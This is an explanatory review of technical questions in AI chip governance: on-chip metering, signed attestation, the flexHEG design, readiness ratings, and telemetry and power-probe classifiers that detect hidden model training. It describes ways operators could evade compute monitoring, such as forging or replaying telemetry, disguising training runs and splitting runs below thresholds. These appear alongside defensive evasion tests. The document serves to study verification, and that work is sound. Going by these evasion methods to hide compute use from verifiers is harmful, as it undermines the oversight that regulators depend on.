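# Technical questions to settle before AI chip governance can be built

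## What is AI chip governance, and what keeps it on paper?

AI chip governance means controlling how people develop and use artificial intelligence through the processors that run it. US law has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some proposals would also use hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in or attached to an AI chip that report on or limit its use. For example, a mechanism could sign a record of how much computation the chip has done, or slow the chip when a licence runs out. Most of these mechanisms are paper designs, meaning that someone has described them in writing but nobody has built and tested a working version.

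An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does many of a neural network's calculations at once, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips in use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Training a large model takes thousands of chips in one cluster, connected by fast links. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which was trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Over 54 days the training run was interrupted 466 times, more than eight times a day, and Meta traced most of the unexpected interruptions to faulty hardware. A security device that stopped anyone from opening a rack would be hard to use in such a cluster, because staff need to open racks to make repairs.

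In training, a developer makes a model by running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) each time. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. Both run on the same chips. Existing rules mostly concern training, which they measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear because developers now also improve a model's results by using more computation during inference.

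### Why chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for starting with hardware. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. States can deny access to chips, and counting operations gives a rough measure of what a model may be able to do. Data and algorithms lack these properties because anyone who holds them can copy them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that the supply chain runs through very few companies, and that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule about those chips would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

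Two trends weaken the case for governing AI through chips. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so models trained below a fixed compute threshold can become more capable over time. Developers have also begun to train models across continents over ordinary internet connections, which would make a training run much harder to spot. The largest such models in Ansari's review had about 10 billion parameters (weights), compared with 405 billion for Meta's, so the review does not yet show that frontier models can be trained this way. Ansari nonetheless thinks that frontier training could become less physically visible within a decade if the trend continues.

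The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on what developers report about themselves, and according to Ansari, none has established an independent technical way to verify it. This is the more immediate gap, and hardware-enabled mechanisms are meant to fill it.

### One claim, from the chip to the verifier

Suppose the operator of a cluster, meaning whoever owns or runs the chips, claims that "this cluster trained no model above 10^26 FLOP". The verifier is whoever checks that claim, whether a regulator, an auditor or another state. US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

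AI chip governance first requires metering, which means keeping a trustworthy count of the operations a chip performs. AI chips already contain performance counters, which engineers use to find faults and tune speed, and some of these count floating-point operations. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset them, so their counts can't serve as proof. Metering is hard even when every chip reports accurately, because chips pass results back and forth during a training run. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and returns its result with a label of 3,000. If the first chip adds that label to its own tally, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000, because it has counted its own 2,000 operations twice.

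The cluster's total operations aren't enough to check the claim, because the claim concerns training only. Suppose the cluster performed 3 × 10^26 operations over the year, and the operator states that 80% was inference and 20% was training. Training would then come to 6 × 10^25 operations, and the claim would hold. But if the whole cluster was actually training one model, that model used three times the threshold of 10^26. Petrie and Aarne use the same false 80/20 split to show how ordinary bookkeeping could fail. The verifier therefore needs workload classification, a way of inferring what kind of work a chip was doing. Classification is unnecessary only if the cluster's total for all work stays under 10^26, and a large commercial cluster would soon exceed that. Classification alone would also miss an operator who declares several training runs as unrelated, each below the threshold, when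 each run continues from where the last one stopped.

Next, the chip signs its readings. It generates a pair of linked cryptographic keys and keeps the private key on the chip, and the verifier receives the public key before measurement starts. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that a reading came from that chip and was not changed on the way. The signature does not show that the reading was accurate. An operator who has altered the meter will get a valid signature on a false reading, and an operator who has copied the private key can sign false readings without the chip. The readings are therefore reliable only if the chip's tamper resistance protects both the meter and the private key.

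Reporting an exact count might reveal a developer's methods, so the chips could pool their signed records and release one short certificate stating that no model's training total exceeded the limit. The verifier checks the signatures against a register of public keys, and also checks which firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) the chips were running. A chip's signed statement about its identity and software is called a remote attestation. The verifier also has to know that the records are complete as well as genuine, since the certificate claims that no model exceeded the limit. One rack of unregistered chips, or one month without records, would leave that claim unsupported.

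All of these steps depend on the fourth question, about keys and updates. Firmware has flaws and needs replacing, and a chip should accept new firmware only with a valid signature. Whoever can produce that signature can also rewrite the meter. On consumer devices, the manufacturer signs the firmware, and one state may trust the manufacturer while its rival will not. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update should need approval from *k* out of *n* named parties, so that none of them could act alone.

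Other mechanisms need fewer answers than this one, as the table shows.

| Mechanism | Classification | Metering | Tamper resistance | Keys and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check: is the chip where its owner claims? | Not needed | Not needed | Needed: with a copied key, another chip could answer instead | Needed: the verifier must know which keys are genuine |
| Compute report: how much work did the chips do? | Needed if the rule covers only training | Needed | Needed, though evidence of tampering afterwards may be enough | Needed: new firmware could change the count |
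| Compute cap: the chip stops at a limit | Needed if inference is to continue past the limit | Needed | Needed, and the chip must react before the operator gets round the cap | Needed: somebody can raise or lower the cap |
| Licence: the chip works only while a licence lasts | Not needed if the licence covers all work | Needed, unless the licence runs by the clock | Needed, as for a cap | Needed above all: the issuer can stop the chip |

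Location checks avoid the two questions about what a chip computes. They are also the only one of the four mechanisms in use so far, in a tool from Nvidia. A licence that allows a fixed amount of computing work of any kind also avoids the need to classify that work, but it gives the issuer a great deal of power.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research funder ARIA, proposes a design called flexHEG. It places each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor monitors the data and instructions that go in and out, checks whether the operator has kept to a rule, and signs the result. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the private key and can optionally blow tiny fuses that permanently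 disable the chip. The operator might use the design only to prove claims, or a group of states might load rules that the hardware enforces, with a compulsory firmware update about every three months. The design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it for back doors. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, and they expect early versions to compromise on security and on the sophistication of the rules.

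### Who might cheat

How good the answers have to be depends on who is making the claim. A cloud tenant rents chips over a network and has no physical access to them, but can disguise a training run as something else or split it between providers. Ansari reports a RAND calculation in which the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, is split into 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. The cloud provider can help the verifier check a tenant's claims, because it already records chip-hours, power and network traffic for billing. If the verifier trusts the provider, physical tampering is hardly a concern, and the remaining problems are mostly classifying workloads and getting providers to compare their records.

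A hardware operator has the chips in its own building, and all four questions apply to it. Petrie and Aarne treat companies under domestic regulation as covert adversaries, who will cheat if they expect to get away with it. An operator can look for flaws in firmware, open a few chosen machines, or secretly connect clusters it has declared separate. Its main handicap is that any of its staff may talk. Petrie and Aarne assume that a company would confine such a scheme to a few trusted people, though they note that Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests involved dozens of employees.

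A state can put hundreds of specialists to work in laboratories dedicated to taking chips apart. It may also have helped design or manufacture the hardware meant to monitor it, and could have left a weakness there. Ansari considers such a back door the more serious danger because it reaches every chip made from the design, whereas physically editing chips one at a time does not scale to thousands of them. The same paper concludes that governance hardware need not be unbreakable. It should make cheating cost companies more than complying, and it should leave traces when a state attacks its own chips, much as international nuclear inspectors look for signs of diversion rather than trying to make it impossible.

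That standard works for a state that wants to be seen keeping an agreement. A state that has decided to withdraw openly does not mind leaving traces, so only a mechanism that disables the chip in time would help against it. The three kinds of adversary call for quite different hardware, and readers cannot tell from the word "tamper-proof" alone which of them a proposal is meant to stop.

### How far along the mechanisms are

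Engineers often rate a technology's maturity by its technology readiness level, from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system in routine operation). Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, condensed the nine levels into four tiers and in April 2026 applied them to 20 governance mechanisms from proposals published since 2022. Seven of the mechanisms monitor the use of compute, six verify claims about it and seven enforce limits.

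| Tier | Readiness levels | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Engineering work remains, but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registers |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, without a working prototype | On-chip metering, flexHEG, off-switches, licences that the hardware enforces |
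| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to a working system | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval |

The paper stage corresponds to the lower two tiers, levels 1 to 3. Most of what Ansari puts in the top tier, such as billing records, inspectors and customs rules, works outside the chip and requires no special chip features. Controls built into the chip itself get lower ratings.

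The same mechanism can also fall into two tiers, depending on how hostile its environment is. Workload classification counts as deployable in a cooperative cloud, but as near-term where the customer is trying to evade it. Location checks in software are near-term, but making them withstand serious tampering needs research. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments consider requiring new AI chips to have always-on, tamper-resistant location mechanisms, and not to run unless they can securely attest to their location. This is the harder version of location checking, combined with something close to a licence. Ansari advises governments to fund research into mechanisms at this stage, and warns against laws that assume the mechanisms already exist.

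Ansari compared the 20 mechanisms with four settings: domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a multilateral treaty with its own inspectorate, and self-regulation by industry. His central finding is that domestic regulation can largely make do with what is available, while a treaty between states that distrust each other relies on mechanisms in the lower half of the scale: on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, flexHEG and hardware off-switches. His list for treaties also includes physical inspection and controls on chipmaking equipment, which states can use today, but physical inspection only lets inspectors count the machines in a data centre, not find out what those machines have computed.

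The ratings deserve some caution because they are one author's reading of published work. Ansari did not build or test anything or poll a panel of experts, and says that companies or intelligence agencies may be further along than the open literature indicates. "Requires R&D" therefore means that nobody has published a working version, and does not necessarily mean that one would be hard to make. The evidence behind the high ratings also has gaps. For example, power monitoring is rated deployable for coarse detection of AI training, but Ansari found no published study of its false alarm rate.

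Later papers have built on this kind of inventory more than they have checked it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) repeats the observation that enforcement mechanisms are largely policy proposals rather than designs a chip engineer could build, and credits it to earlier feasibility taxonomies. *Beyond Training* (2026) applies Ansari's scale to 20 mechanisms for governing inference. Twelve have a counterpart in hardware, and three of those would depend directly on it, so a delay in the chips would delay them too.

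The other half of Ansari's argument is about timing. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to spread. Work started now would therefore take effect between 2032 and 2034. He guesses that the current concentration of chipmaking, which gives a few governments the leverage to demand such features, will weaken between 2032 and 2036. Petrie and Aarne give a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts, but Onni Aarne contributed to both estimates, so they are not independent. Petrie and Aarne hoped flexHEG would be ready by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had yet fabricated the design or tested it against physical attack. Petrie and Aarne do mention a flexHEG prototype that takes fine-grained readings of power draw, but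 this is one of several inputs the full design would use.

### What the 2024 workshop left open

The most detailed list of obstacles to AI chip governance comes from an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. The workshop ran no experiments. O'Gara and colleagues wrote up its discussion of four mechanisms: verifiable reports on training and inference, proof of which chips a cluster contains, location checks, and "offline licensing", in which a chip needs a new cryptographic licence after a set amount of work. For each mechanism, they described how it might work, how someone might attack it, and what nobody yet knew.

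Many of the questions arise because the chip's user may be the attacker, with physical access and plenty of time. Security features on today's chips mostly protect a user's data from outsiders. Trusted execution environments, for example, are protected areas of a processor that keep code and data safe from the machine's operator, and they seem well suited to housing a meter. But their makers did not design them to withstand an owner who can open the case unsupervised, so the report calls for rigorous tests of existing parts before anyone relies on them. Much of the research on physical protection concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so an enclosure that keeps attackers out must also let heat escape.

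On classification, the participants asked which readings distinguish AI work from other computing, and whether those readings stay reliable when someone deliberately distorts them. They were unsure how much access a monitoring processor needs. Performance counters might be enough, or it might have to read the chip's memory, but wider access means more data can leak and attackers have more to target. On metering, they asked which quantities to count, and how to let a regulator reset the count when a licence is renewed without letting the user reset it too.

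Some of the questions are about scale and daily operations. No single component can monitor a whole cluster, since a network switch, for example, can detect only the devices plugged into it. If the rules tie a fixed set of chips together, technicians need a secure way to replace the ones that fail. Even if false tamper alarms are rare on each chip, they become a regular nuisance across thousands. Some developers want to cut their clusters off from the internet for security, which conflicts with a location check that depends on answering signals from outside. Licensing would require a way to authenticate licences across hundreds of thousands of chips, and a decision on how much work each licence should allow.

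Outsiders can settle only part of this on their own. Chip designs are proprietary, and a chip with secure boot checks at start-up that its firmware carries the right signature, so it will not run code that its manufacturer has not signed. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that researchers without a designer's help begin with FPGAs, general-purpose chips whose circuits the user can rewire, as stand-ins. Tests on an FPGA can show whether a protective technique works in principle, but they reveal less about how it behaves on a processor that runs hotter and faster. A government that wanted to compel action through procurement or export rules would face another obstacle. According to Petrie and colleagues, many of the parts involved, including tamper protection for AI chips, have no technical standard that a rule could cite.

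## Can a chip's own readings show that it is training a model?

In tests on Nvidia chips, a program can tell training from other work about 98% of the time using only a chip's telemetry (readings of its own state, such as power draw, temperature and memory use). Telemetry contains no model weights, training data or prompts, so a verifier can use it without learning an operator's secrets. This accuracy depends on the readings being genuine, and detection can fall well below 98% when an operator disguises training in a way that is new to the program.

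### How training differs from inference

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs data through the model to get a prediction. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. The optimizer update then changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

Each phase of training loads the chip differently. For a typical layer, the forward pass multiplies large tables of numbers once and the backward pass does so twice, so the backward pass takes longer. The update does little arithmetic but reads and writes a lot of memory, so the chip draws less power while it runs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured a chip's current with an external probe and found that the update was the clearest sign of training.

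Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded the power draw of Nvidia chips ten times a second over 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 405 runs of inference. During fine-tuning, each forward pass appears as a short burst of high power, followed by a longer and more variable backward pass. Power also drops at regular intervals, when the program stops to save a copy of the model, and then rises again. During inference, the chip first processes the whole prompt at once, in a short burst of high power, and then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Writing takes longer and draws less power, because the chip spends much of the time fetching weights from memory. The timing depends on how long the answers are and when requests arrive, and under steady demand there are no large regular drops.

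When a model is trained on many chips, another sign of training is that the chips' power use usually rises and falls together. In the most common arrangement, each chip processes its own share of the data, and the chips then combine their results to update the model's weights before any of them starts the next step. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 2 to 16 machines, each with four H100 chips, and found that these shared swings became more pronounced as they added machines. Chips doing inference also exchange data when a model is too big for one chip, but they have no weight updates to combine.

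A verifier would see all this in less detail. Wang and colleagues warn that the power sensors on A100 and H100 chips measure only part of the time and may average their readings over a short period. At one reading a second, a verifier could not see the individual passes of a fast training step, only the pattern over tens of seconds.

### Rahman and Tajdari's experiment

Earlier classifiers had done well with cooperative users. Ansari cites some that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using data from MIT's Supercloud cluster, but he wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Two months later, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia reported such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead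 Telemetry* (2026).

They took nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the host computer. Nvidia's chips provide these readings without slowing down. More detailed measurements are possible, but they slow programs down. Rahman and Tajdari cite a tool called WAVE that distinguishes between kinds of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy but adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a program's running time.

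The experiment covered nine models of GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes), from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and physics simulations. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs. The runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of just under three minutes each.

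Software first cuts each run into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and computes 166 statistics for each, such as averages, spreads, and how regularly the power rises and falls. The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to these statistics, and together the trees give a probability that the chip was training. In the version intended for use, one forest separates AI work from everything else. A second then separates training from inference, ignoring absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed so that it does not depend on what is normal for one chip. Logistic regression, a simpler method, reached only 89.8% on the same data, which suggests that combinations of readings matter more than any single reading.

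The forest labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the windows recorded during model training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (its false positive rate). It did almost as well with windows of only 5 seconds. The paper introduces these figures as a baseline without an adversary, but they cover 1,396 runs, only 983 of which were undisguised, so they must include disguised runs. For most of those, the classifier will have learned from other runs with the same disguise.

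A regulator would also want to know whether the classifier works on chips it wasn't trained on. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the nine GPU models and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each model. It scored 100% on eight of the nine. On the B200, it scored 99.4% according to the paper's text and 99.8% in its table. The classifier needed a variety of chips in training, because when it was trained on one consumer chip, it often did worse than a coin toss on data-centre chips. The test is easier than it looks, because it withheld the chip but not the programs, so the classifier could have learned the same workload from another chip.

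### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of evasion tests, covering 20 families of disguise in all. In each round they devised new disguises, measured how often the existing classifier still detected the training, and then retrained the classifier. In the last round the attacker also knew the classifier's internal workings.

| Round | Detected by the previous round's classifier | Detected after retraining, with the tested family withheld |
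|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, attacker knows the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise 100% of the time. A verifier can't count on having examples, so the right-hand column is more useful. The average detection rate for an unseen disguise was 95.2% across the 18 families whose designers had no inside knowledge, and 92.2% with the two families from the last round included.

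These averages overstate how well the classifier would do against an attacker, who would choose the disguise that works best. The lowest detection rate for any family was 43% for an attacker with inside knowledge and 59% for one without. Detection rates are also hard to interpret without a false positive rate, since a classifier that labelled everything as training would catch every disguise. Rahman and Tajdari give a false positive rate for the classifier overall but not for each of these tests.

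Training spread over several chips was the hardest to hide. The classifier detected all four families of multi-chip disguise at least 99.6% of the time without having seen them before. This is encouraging, because every large training run uses many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the result partly to traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia chips in one machine. None of the nine readings measures that traffic, so the classifier can only have picked it up indirectly, for instance through pauses in the chips' work. The tests used at most eight chips, all in one machine, and models of up to 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari think that training across many machines will remain distinctive, but they haven't tested this or attackers who write their own low-level chip code.

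*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, another ICML 2026 paper, took a different approach. It describes a verifier that learned only the pattern that training Llama language models produces in a chip's power readings, then measured how far each new recording was from that pattern. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to the pattern even though the verifier had not been trained on them. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image model, were further away. BERT, an older kind of language model, was near the boundary.

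Such a verifier needs no examples of inference, other computing or disguises. But it recognises only one kind of training and would classify anything unfamiliar as something else. That suits an operator who wants to confirm that a run matched its declaration. It is less suited to finding hidden runs, because an operator can evade it just by changing the run so that it no longer fits the pattern. The experiment also used a single chip, so it provides no evidence about training across a cluster.

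### Why most alarms could be false

The effect of a 3.06% false positive rate depends on how much training there is to find. If a verifier checks 10,000 windows from a cluster that mostly does inference, and 1% of them are training, it would wrongly flag about 303 of the other 9,900 windows, roughly three times the number of training windows.

- Of the 100 training windows, the classifier flags 98.9%, or about 99.
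- Of the 9,900 other windows, it flags 3.06%, or about 303.
- That makes 402 alarms, of which 99 are right, or about 25%.

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their classifier's alarms were right, but more than 60% of their runs were training. Training could be a far smaller share of the work in a commercial inference cluster, and a larger share of the alarms would then be false. If the classifier checked one window of readings every 30 seconds, a chip doing only inference would set off about 88 false alarms a day, and 10,000 such chips about 880,000.

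A verifier can require a higher probability before raising an alarm, but it will then miss more training. It can instead wait for more evidence. If errors in successive windows were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 25% to 91%, and requiring three would raise it to more than 99%. The classifier would still catch about 97% of the training.

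But the errors aren't independent. A chip usually runs the same program for hours, and whatever made one window look like training will probably still be there in the next. In the extreme case, about 3% of inference programs look like training in every window and the rest never do. Even after a week of monitoring, only a quarter of the flagged chips would then be training. Checking more chips would not help much either, because a large job runs the same program on all of its chips.

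The truth is presumably somewhere between these extremes. The published rate is per window, so it doesn't show whether the false alarms came from a few programs or were scattered over many. Runs of three minutes are also too short to show how errors behave over days. If the false alarms do cluster in a few programs, the verifier can also investigate each of those programs once and retrain the classifier with it, so that one explanation would resolve thousands of alarms.

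Repeated checks also make the 43% worst case less of a problem, if that figure is a share of windows, as the paper's overall accuracy is. A large training run lasts for weeks, which leaves time to check many windows, and a chip flagged in 43% of them would stand out from chips flagged in 3%. This works only if no legitimate program triggers alarms at a similar rate.

### Does training have to use more energy?

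Rahman and Tajdari argue that the physics of training helps a verifier detect it. The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a token takes three times as much computation as inference on it, and about three times the energy. They write that an operator can move that energy use around but cannot eliminate it and still change the weights.

Training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference, but a training chip doesn't necessarily draw more power, because power is energy per second. A chip that trains on 1,000 tokens and a chip that runs inference on 3,000 tokens in the same time do the same amount of computation and could draw the same power. None of the nine readings shows how many tokens a chip has processed.

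The measurements support this objection. Wang and colleagues found that power rises with the size of the model or the number of requests only until the chip nears its limit. Beyond that point, extra work takes longer instead of drawing more power. In Vercellino and colleagues' tests, a machine with four H100s serving a busy stream of requests levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts, about 80% of its rated maximum. When they simulated whole data centres, the inference site peaked at 80% of its rated power and the training site at 73%. Their training jobs were not tuned to use the chips fully, so the order could easily reverse, and an earlier study of Microsoft's cloud found that training draws more. A verifier could not tell a training site from an inference site by the level of power alone.

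Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 variants of non-training work on an H100 and compared how many operations each performed per byte fetched from memory. In 35.3% of the variants, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. They conclude that a classifier has to look at patterns over time.

Even if the verifier could get a token count elsewhere, say from billing records, the factor of three would be hard to detect as excess energy. Wang and colleagues report that serving 256 requests at once instead of one cuts the energy per generated token by a factor of 17 to 72. An honest operator with few customers could therefore easily use more energy per token than an efficient one that was also training. The energy argument does show that hidden training uses chip time and electricity that could have gone to paying customers, but it doesn't give the verifier a reading that establishes whether training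 is taking place.

### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to teach models to reason, includes inference as part of training. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) divides each training step into three phases. In the first, called the rollout, the model generates a large batch of answers, which is physically inference. Software or another model then scores the answers, and a backward pass updates the weights. The updated model generates the next batch.

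The rollout often takes most of the time:

| Source | Training run | Share spent generating text |
|---|---|---|
| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | Qwen3-32B, ordinary answers | 49% of step time |
| The same survey | Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning | 58% of step time |
| *SortedRL* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% of computing resources |
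| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Model with 8 billion parameters, second stage | 81% of step time |
| The same paper | Model with 30 billion parameters, second stage | 87% of step time |

The first two rows come from a survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), which includes its own measurements, and the third from *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on scheduling such runs. The share grows as answers get longer, and it isn't always high. In an earlier and much cheaper stage, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 23% for its larger model. But reinforcement learning can also be the most expensive part of a project. For the same larger model, a later stage used 1,223 chip-hours, and the paper puts that whole kind of reinforcement learning at 1,697 chip-hours, against 327 for the project's other training stages combined. (The project started from existing models,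 whose original training is not in the count.)

When the same chips both generate text and update the model, they alternate between the two over minutes. The larger Cantonese model typically spent 770 seconds of an 889-second step generating text, so a perfect classifier would correctly label most of the 30-second windows as inference. If a verifier tried to limit false alarms by flagging a chip only when most of its windows looked like training, the verifier would clear a chip that was taking part in training all day.

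Developers also increasingly run generation and updating on separate chips so that both can happen at once, as *ReFlow* (2026) notes. The generating chips never run a backward pass, and their telemetry would match that of chips answering customers. The updating chips would still reveal the training if the verifier monitored them too, but a verifier who counted only those chips would miss much of the computation that went into the model.

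Whoever writes the rule will have to decide whether generating answers for reinforcement learning counts as training. There is a good case for counting it, because the model would have nothing to learn from without those answers. A rule that counted only weight updates would also reward developers for shifting effort into generation. But counting generation requires the verifier to know what happened to the text after the chip produced it, and a chip's power draw and temperature can't reveal that. The best outward sign may be the updated weights that the generating chips must keep receiving, which a check on the traffic between machines could detect. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement-learning runs among their training workloads, so their 98.2% result doesn't show how the classifier would handle them.

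### Three conditions on the hardware

All of Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the readings are what the chip measured. The power reading is accurate enough on ordinary work. They connected a desktop computer through a smart plug, which measures the power drawn from the wall, and found that wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the chip reported. A cloud tenant can't easily alter the readings, because the provider controls the software that collects them, but an operator with its own data centre controls that software itself. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such an operator could invent readings, or replay readings recorded during permitted work while the chip did something else, and that no improvement to the classifier would help.

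For this kind of operator, Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions:

- **A protected path for the readings.** The monitoring program must get its data from a source that the operator's software cannot change, such as a secure area in the chip's firmware.
- **An authenticated channel.** The chip must sign the readings with a key held in hardware, and include a fresh number from the verifier each time so that old recordings are useless.
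- **Secure start-up of the monitoring software.** Otherwise the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

No published chip meets all three, so the 98.2% describes only the classifier, which is half of the system needed against a hostile operator. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) are trying to do without such a chip. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, they look for signs of use that can still be measured when neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy.

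### More study or a build?

Researchers could answer many of the open questions about classification just by recording more data from existing chips. They could record the same nine readings during reinforcement learning, measure false alarms per program over several days, and include services with many simultaneous users, which Rahman and Tajdari name as a gap. They could also repeat the tests on chips from other makers, such as Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. A few months of work on rented machines might settle whether false alarms cluster, which matters more to a regulator than another half a percentage point of accuracy.

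Recordings from a large cluster are harder to get. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that leading AI companies have runs of a realistic size but probably won't label them for outsiders, and that individual researchers, who would label theirs, have no large runs. The post proposes that publicly funded clusters publish labelled telemetry, beginning with Alps in Switzerland, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and has been used to develop Apertus, an open language model. The post concedes that volunteers are the operators nobody is worried about. This matters little for measuring false alarms, which come from honest work. The proposal needs an organisation and some data storage, but no new hardware.

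Recordings collected through ordinary software can't settle the three hardware conditions, because they don't show whether an operator could forge the readings on a protected chip. Someone has to build the protected path and ask a red team to try to feed it false data. The path would carry only nine numbers a second from each chip, so a first version could be slow and simple and still be enough for this test.

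## Can the work be identified if the chip's readings cannot be trusted?

The work can be identified to some extent. On one Nvidia chip, researchers identified the type of work with 97% accuracy from the current in its power cable, without using the chip's readings. Another method, which gives a chip puzzles and times its answers, can show that the chip is busy but not what it is doing. Both methods avoid the main weakness of telemetry, which is that an operator with its own data centre can forge it. Monfared and colleagues note that even Nvidia's H100 keeps no sealed log of its use.

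### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured a single H200, a data-centre GPU, with a Rogowski probe, a flexible coil that clips around a cable and picks up the magnetic field of the current inside. Nobody has to cut the cable or install software on the chip. The probe responds only to changes in the current, so it shows the pattern of the chip's electricity use rather than the amount. The equipment took about 10 million samples a second, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry tests used one reading a second.

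Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long. Of these, 680 came from 17 open language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, each recorded ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, generating random numbers and leaving the chip idle. Software reduced each recording to 30 statistics, most of them describing how much of the current's fluctuation is fast and how much is slow. The classifier was a pair of random forests, as in the telemetry study.

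Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier labelled 97% of the 930 recordings correctly. Since 510 of them were training, a program that always answered "training" would have scored 55%. Macro-F1 is a stricter measure. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three classes (training, inference and non-AI work), so the 170 inference recordings count as much as the 510 training ones. The F1 score for a class is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *R* is the share of that class's recordings that the classifier labels correctly and *P* is the share of its answers for that class that are right. F1 is high only when both are high. The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.955, compared with 0.24 for a program that always answers "training".

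They tested the classifier only on models it had not been trained on. Otherwise, it could have scored well by recognising a particular model from other recordings of the same job. Testing on unfamiliar models also matters because a verifier will encounter models that nobody outside the developer's company has recorded.

The classifier would work with cheaper equipment that samples more slowly. With 1/256 as many samples, or about 38,000 a second, it was still right about 95% of the time, because most of the signal from AI work is in fluctuations slower than 20,000 cycles a second.

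The inference recordings cover only models processing prompts, not the longer phase in which they generate answers. This gap matters more than the sampling speed, because it means the 97% describes only how well the classifier can tell training from prompt processing.

### What it costs to hide from the probe

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training, using four disguises meant to make it look like inference. They used each disguise on all 17 models. The table shows how often the classifier still detected the training, with 95% confidence ranges across the models.

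| What the classifier had learned from | Three weaker disguises | Most effective disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings only | 74–100% | 30–74% |
| Ordinary recordings and the three disguises not under test | 99–100% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an extra rule for weight updates | – | 98–100% |
| All four disguises, tested on new models | 100% | 86–100% |

The extra rule checks for the brief drop in current that comes with a weight update. This drop barely changes statistics taken over a whole five-second recording. The rule added no false alarms on the ordinary recordings, but only because Gargiulo and Kulp chose its threshold using those same recordings.

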